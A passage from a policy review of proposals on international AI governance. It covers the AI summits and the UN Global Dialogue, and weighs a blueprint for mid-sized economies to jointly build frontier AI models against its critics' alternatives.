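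The published plans for Geneva also show no sign of the two participation tracks. They bring governments, companies, researchers and civil society together under one theme, without a separate core group for advanced AI.

The **frequency** of the summits is moving away from what both the memo and de Zoete recommend. The gaps between them have grown from about six months to nine, then twelve, and the Geneva summit, due on 21 and 22 June 2027, will come 16 months after Delhi. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes "Road to Geneva" events beforehand, but these are open consultations rather than technical meetings where leading AI countries check each other's progress.

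### The UN Global Dialogue

The memo also recommended regular contact with the United Nations, which was then planning its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Before it opened, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later expert meeting where some participants called the Dialogue the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract.

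The UN also has a 40-member scientific panel on AI. Its co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, chose not to make policy recommendations because they argued that these would politicise the panel's evidence. The summits could therefore take on the work of turning evidence into commitments. The Dialogue's second session is due in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, so it could easily feed into the summit, as the memo recommended. But the Dialogue is not yet a stable partner, because its current mandate ends with that session.

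Access to companies no longer sets the AI summits apart from other international meetings. In June 2026, France brought executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lunch with G7 leaders. Velasco's essay argued that companies could not have made the Seoul commitments at a meeting as focused on states as the G7, and Tanner and colleagues report no comparable safety commitments from the lunch.

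In July 2026, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. A small group that includes both China and the United States would be more useful in these conditions, though probably also harder to assemble.

### The 2026 sequel

In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues, again including Martinet, published a follow-up, *One Year Later*. It renews the case for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. The summary's list of renewed proposals omits hosting, probably because the series now has hosts through 2028.

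The first memo said that the flexible model had worked well and recommended adding structure gradually. But the sequel says that informal governance and host-driven agendas are limiting the summits' long-term effect on policy, and that the next phase should be about "institutional maturity". In 2025 the main concern about focus was too many topics and competing forums. The sequel adds the risk that a growing public event will crowd out sustained work on frontier AI.

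The UN's telecommunications agency had been more optimistic in 2025, reporting that the summits were already becoming more structured. Switzerland's preparations fit the sequel's description better than the agency's, except that the hosts were chosen earlier.

No government appears to have said that it adopted any of the memo's recommendations. The Oxford Martin School does say that its AI initiative helped set the agenda for the global summit through an official preparatory dialogue in India. That suggests some access to the organisers, but it is not evidence that India followed the memo. Hosts also have practical reasons to plan ahead and help their successors, so Switzerland, India and the Emirates might have done so without the memo.

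## A joint frontier AI project for mid-sized economies

Most governments at the AI summits have no frontier developer of their own, so they negotiate over systems that foreign companies build. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their money, chips and researchers to build frontier models together. It calls these countries "AI bridge powers", meaning states that have real AI talent and infrastructure but are too small to stay at the frontier alone.

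Martinet was the only lead drafter among the memo's 29 authors, so it reflects his own work more closely than his other main papers do. The Paris Peace Forum, where two of his co-authors work, credited the memo to Bengio and a list of institutions in its press release, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025), and did not name Martinet. In February 2026, he and Yohann Ralle, a co-author from the non-profit The Future Society, retold the argument for a wider audience in *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, on the OECD's AI policy site.

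### Dependency or weakness

According to the memo, a country that runs its ministries and companies on American or Chinese AI becomes dependent on the supplier's government, which could exploit its data, worsen the terms or cut off access. The country could limit its use of foreign AI to avoid this, but it would then fall behind others in productivity, science and military power.

In November 2025, the memo's best available example of dependency was a cloud service outage. A better one came in mid-2026, when the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. The restriction barred foreign nationals, including customers in the EU, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment and the best-known critic of plans like the blueprint, says in *The Moonshot* (2026) that the motive was domestic cybersecurity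 and that officials barely considered the effect on allies.

The memo compares four ways for a country to get frontier AI. Developers keep control of closed models, while anyone can download and run an open one.

| Strategy | Reaches the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Import closed models** | Nearly, but months behind and with revocable access | No | Cheap at first, with lasting dependency |
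| **Adopt open models** | No, more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| **Back national champions** | No, because efforts are fragmented | Partly | No, because countries duplicate infrastructure |
| **Build jointly** | Yes, with pooled resources and good choices | Yes | Yes, because members share costs |

In the blueprint's table, only the joint project does well in every column. The table is adapted from one in *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), but leaves out that version's row for research consortia, a similar idea that includes proposals for a "CERN for AI". *Airbus for AI* rated these consortia uncompetitive because they have the wrong incentives for making products and little access to capital.

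Its case against open models is also uneven. The table puts them more than six months behind, while a later passage puts the lag at only three months for some capabilities. A country can keep running a downloaded model even if its maker stops releasing new ones, so open models may be good enough for a school or a tax office. Abecassis and colleagues accept this for many commercial uses. They worry more about defence, where licences may forbid use, and about security agencies blocking the release of the most capable open models.

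The low rating for national champions has held up better. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that neither France's Mistral nor Canada's Cohere had yet reached the amount of training compute that California law uses to define a frontier model.

### Why pooling helps with training

Compute is the processing power that AI systems run on, most of it from specialised chips. Developers need it for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which is running the model to answer users. Martinet and Ralle compare training to writing a book and inference to printing copies, since writing is a one-time cost while printing costs rise with each copy.

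Ten countries could share the cost of training one model instead of each paying to train a similar one. They would save much less on inference, because each country's bill depends on how much its own people use the model.

The memo projects that the leading compute cluster of 2028 will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion in 2025. If ten members split that equally, each would pay $2.06 billion, which most rich countries could afford. But the figure covers only one purchase of chips, servers and networking equipment. It excludes buildings, electricity, staff, inference and the next cluster, which the project would soon need to stay at the frontier. A note in the memo adds that leading labs may undertake several such projects a year.

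The projection could be far too low. It assumes cluster costs keep growing 1.9-fold a year, but the same note cites another estimate of $10 billion to $100 billion for 2028. At the top of that range, each of the ten members would owe $10 billion.

Leicht estimates that the whole project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. This includes $275–300 billion for chips and data centres, $65 billion for staff, and $80 billion for maintaining public and industry support, for example through electricity subsidies. He warns that his compute figures might be "off by a lot". On his estimate, an equal share for ten members would be $50 billion, about 24 times each member's share of the cost of the 2028 cluster.

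Part of the difference comes from method. Leicht assumes the project would copy the American labs, because theirs is the only approach known to work. Abecassis and colleagues want to spend some of the money on research that might reach the frontier with less compute.

### Counting the chips

According to the memo's chart of global AI compute in October 2025, the United States had 1,079,000 "H100 equivalents", a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. China had 231,000 and the rest of the G7 had 79,000 combined, so the United States had nearly 14 times as much compute as the other G7 members together.

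These numbers come from a list of known chip clusters kept by the research group Epoch AI, whose researchers estimated in 2025 that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The true totals are therefore much higher, and the ratio is reliable only if the sample is representative. The chart also leaves out possible members outside the G7, such as South Korea, India and the Netherlands.

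To narrow the gap, Abecassis and colleagues rely on capacity that Europe has yet to build. They expected five EU "gigafactories" to supply more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, or more than half a million in total. Leicht's version of the project needs about 3 million newer, more powerful chips, drawing 5–6 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computers. Epoch also estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, so the capacity planned in 2025 is a shrinking share of the total.

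The memo acknowledges in its notes that bridge powers would need American chips and assumes that they can keep buying them. Leicht considers access to these chips the hard part of getting compute, since a government that cuts allies off from a model could also refuse to sell them the chips to build a rival. He proposes threatening to withhold things that American chipmakers need, such as chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML.

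At first, members would depend on American chips instead of American models. That would probably still be an improvement, because a chip normally keeps working after delivery, while a supplier can end access to a model overnight.

### Counting the researchers

According to the memo, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. The 100 are the most-cited people with the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar. A British scientist at a Californian company would count towards the 87, as would an American working in London. An Iranian in Seattle would also count, although Iran is unlikely to join the project.

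The memo does not say how many of the 87 already work in a bridge power. A partnership could hire those in Toronto or Paris without asking them to emigrate, but those in California would have to leave some of the best-paid jobs in the world. Martinet and Ralle blur this difference when they write that countries outside the United States and China "possess" a majority of the world's top researchers, a claim the count does not support.

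Citations are also an imperfect guide to who can build a frontier model, because they measure the influence of papers, some of them decades old. Leicht thinks the project would need about 3,000 technical staff, mostly people who had worked at frontier labs. Abecassis and colleagues hope that good salaries and a more responsible mission would bring researchers home. That may work for some, but the figure of 87 doesn't show how many would return.

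### DeepSeek and cheap catching up

Abecassis and colleagues argue that performance doesn't depend only on money, because China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral came close to the frontier while spending less. The memo describes their performance as "below but comparable to" that of frontier models, which the OECD article shortens to "comparable".

The low figures people quote for Chinese models usually cover only the final training run. Leicht points out that they omit the experiments leading up to it and the compute that a lab's own coding agents use.

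DeepSeek may also have used distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The accusation doesn't prove that DeepSeek used distillation, or establish how it built the earlier models that the memo referred to.

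DeepSeek is an odd example for the blueprint to use, even if distillation didn't matter. It shows that a developer can follow the frontier cheaply, but the memo rejects following as a strategy. If distillation did matter, the example is worse, because distillation works only while the leaders let outsiders use their best models, and the project is supposed to protect its members when that access ends.

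### CERN, Airbus and what members would get

Abecassis and colleagues cite both CERN and Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with American companies. These are quite different models, since CERN shares the cost of equipment that no single member could afford and publishes its findings, while Airbus sells planes. Tan and colleagues prefer Airbus because a company has to make something customers want. They would start with four labs rather than twenty.

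Another reason CERN is the weaker comparison is that its physics has no significant military use, whereas frontier AI is a strategic asset that spies will try to steal (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

The blueprint borrows from both. It proposes a few core sites, fewer than the number of member states, so that researchers work close together. Members could contribute money, computing time, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on their contributions. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to its managers. The memo does not list founding members, set a total budget or specify voting rules. It also leaves open whether the partnership would license its models or release them to everyone.

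In return, members would have guaranteed and cheap access to the models, and their companies could adapt them for particular industries instead of each training one from scratch. Governments would also have more influence in negotiations over AI. Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is "not all-or-nothing", since even a project that fell short would leave behind trained people, good datasets and useful infrastructure.

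Leicht disagrees, arguing that a second-rate substitute won't protect anyone if the United States restricts access to its best models, and that countries can buy the better product if it doesn't. The memo's statement that only frontier-competitive models would reduce the risks of dependency and weakness is close to a concession of this point. The by-products are real, but they don't solve the problem that justifies the project.

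### Importing AI on better terms

Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, an earlier essay, argues that mid-sized economies should buy frontier AI and put their effort into the contracts. He separates three risks that the word "dependency" runs together:

- **Higher prices.** A country can keep several suppliers and make it easy to switch.
- **Rationing when compute is scarce.** It can spread its inference across data centres in different countries.
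- **A complete cut-off.** It can run its most sensitive systems on its own secure infrastructure and help keep a developer such as Mistral alive as a fallback.

He also warns that a publicly funded frontier project would fail slowly, while ministers kept hearing that it was going well, put off other plans, and perhaps pushed companies to use its inferior models. Leicht and Ball (2026) say in *The Race Worth Winning* that mid-sized economies can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

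The Fable 5 shutdown was the third risk on Martinet's list, and it brought him somewhat closer to the blueprint's position. In *The Moonshot* he accepts that a joint frontier project may become the only route to real sovereignty. He still expects governments to refuse the cost and settle for managed dependence.

Replying to that essay in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes a cheaper use for a coalition. Members would use their combined hold over parts of the chip supply chain to bargain for access to American models. The United States could try to split off members one at a time, but it could do the same to a joint AI project, and the bargaining coalition would have far less money at stake.

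### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield instead proposes that the United States build frontier AI with its allies and the leading Western companies. He compares this with a purely private project and a single-country one, and ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and preventing misuse. He ranks it second for security and last for feasibility.

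He reasons that no government could easily misuse the system alone, because several democratic governments would have to agree on important decisions. The partnership would also combine American companies with the Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean firms that supply the chip industry, which would avoid the blueprint's problem of buying chips from a rival. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, where countries that pay more get more technology and earlier access. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

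Belfield wrote in September 2024. After the Fable 5 shutdown, allies would want firm guarantees before paying for a US-led system. His ranking also omits a coalition without the United States, so it doesn't show whether the one proposed in the blueprint would be safer or merely more independent.

### Racing and the case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, opposes building the next generation of frontier systems for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's R1 model, trained with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would already have exceeded that limit, so the ban would rule out the joint project. (David Abecassis,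 a co-author of the paper, is not the Adrien Abecassis who worked on the blueprint.)

They argue that nobody knows how to make a superhuman system reliably safe and that governments would not accept even a 10% chance of extinction from any other technology. If one developer stops alone, the others will overtake it, so the halt has to cover every country. They concede that the political will for this does not exist.

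In their proposal, they also estimate that if the United States and China stopped without binding anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. This is awkward for the blueprint because a successful joint project would shorten that time.

The blueprint does not directly address the worry that another frontier developer would worsen racing. It comes closest when it argues that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and so push other labs to behave better, a "race-to-the-top". It adds that the partnership would not have to chase short-term profit. But it also promises members stronger militaries and warns that time to act is running out, which are common reasons for racing. The project might replace several national efforts, but none of those is at the frontier, so it would still add a frontier developer.

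The memo also doesn't specify a level of danger at which the partnership would stop. This omission is surprising because Martinet and Segerie both work at CeSIA, which campaigns for red lines.

### What governments had done by late 2026

On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced a European public-private initiative for research on sovereign AI (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The European Future AI Lab will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It is the closest project yet to the blueprint, though on a European scale. Its initial funding is roughly equal to the memo's estimate of the cost of one leading training run in 2026.

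Europe still spreads its compute thinly, as an earlier EU project shows. In June the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The prize included up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for one year, according to FCT, Portugal's science funding agency.

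The Commission is also preparing to depend on foreign models more safely. The Record reports that the Commission is drawing up contingency measures for another cut-off and will explore buying access jointly. This approach is closer to Leicht's advice than to Martinet's.

Outside Europe, mid-sized economies have cooperated more on testing AI than on building it. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway promised in November to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Bengio and Nicolas Miailhe, who both co-wrote the blueprint, signed for their organisations. No government appears to have credited the blueprint for any of these steps.
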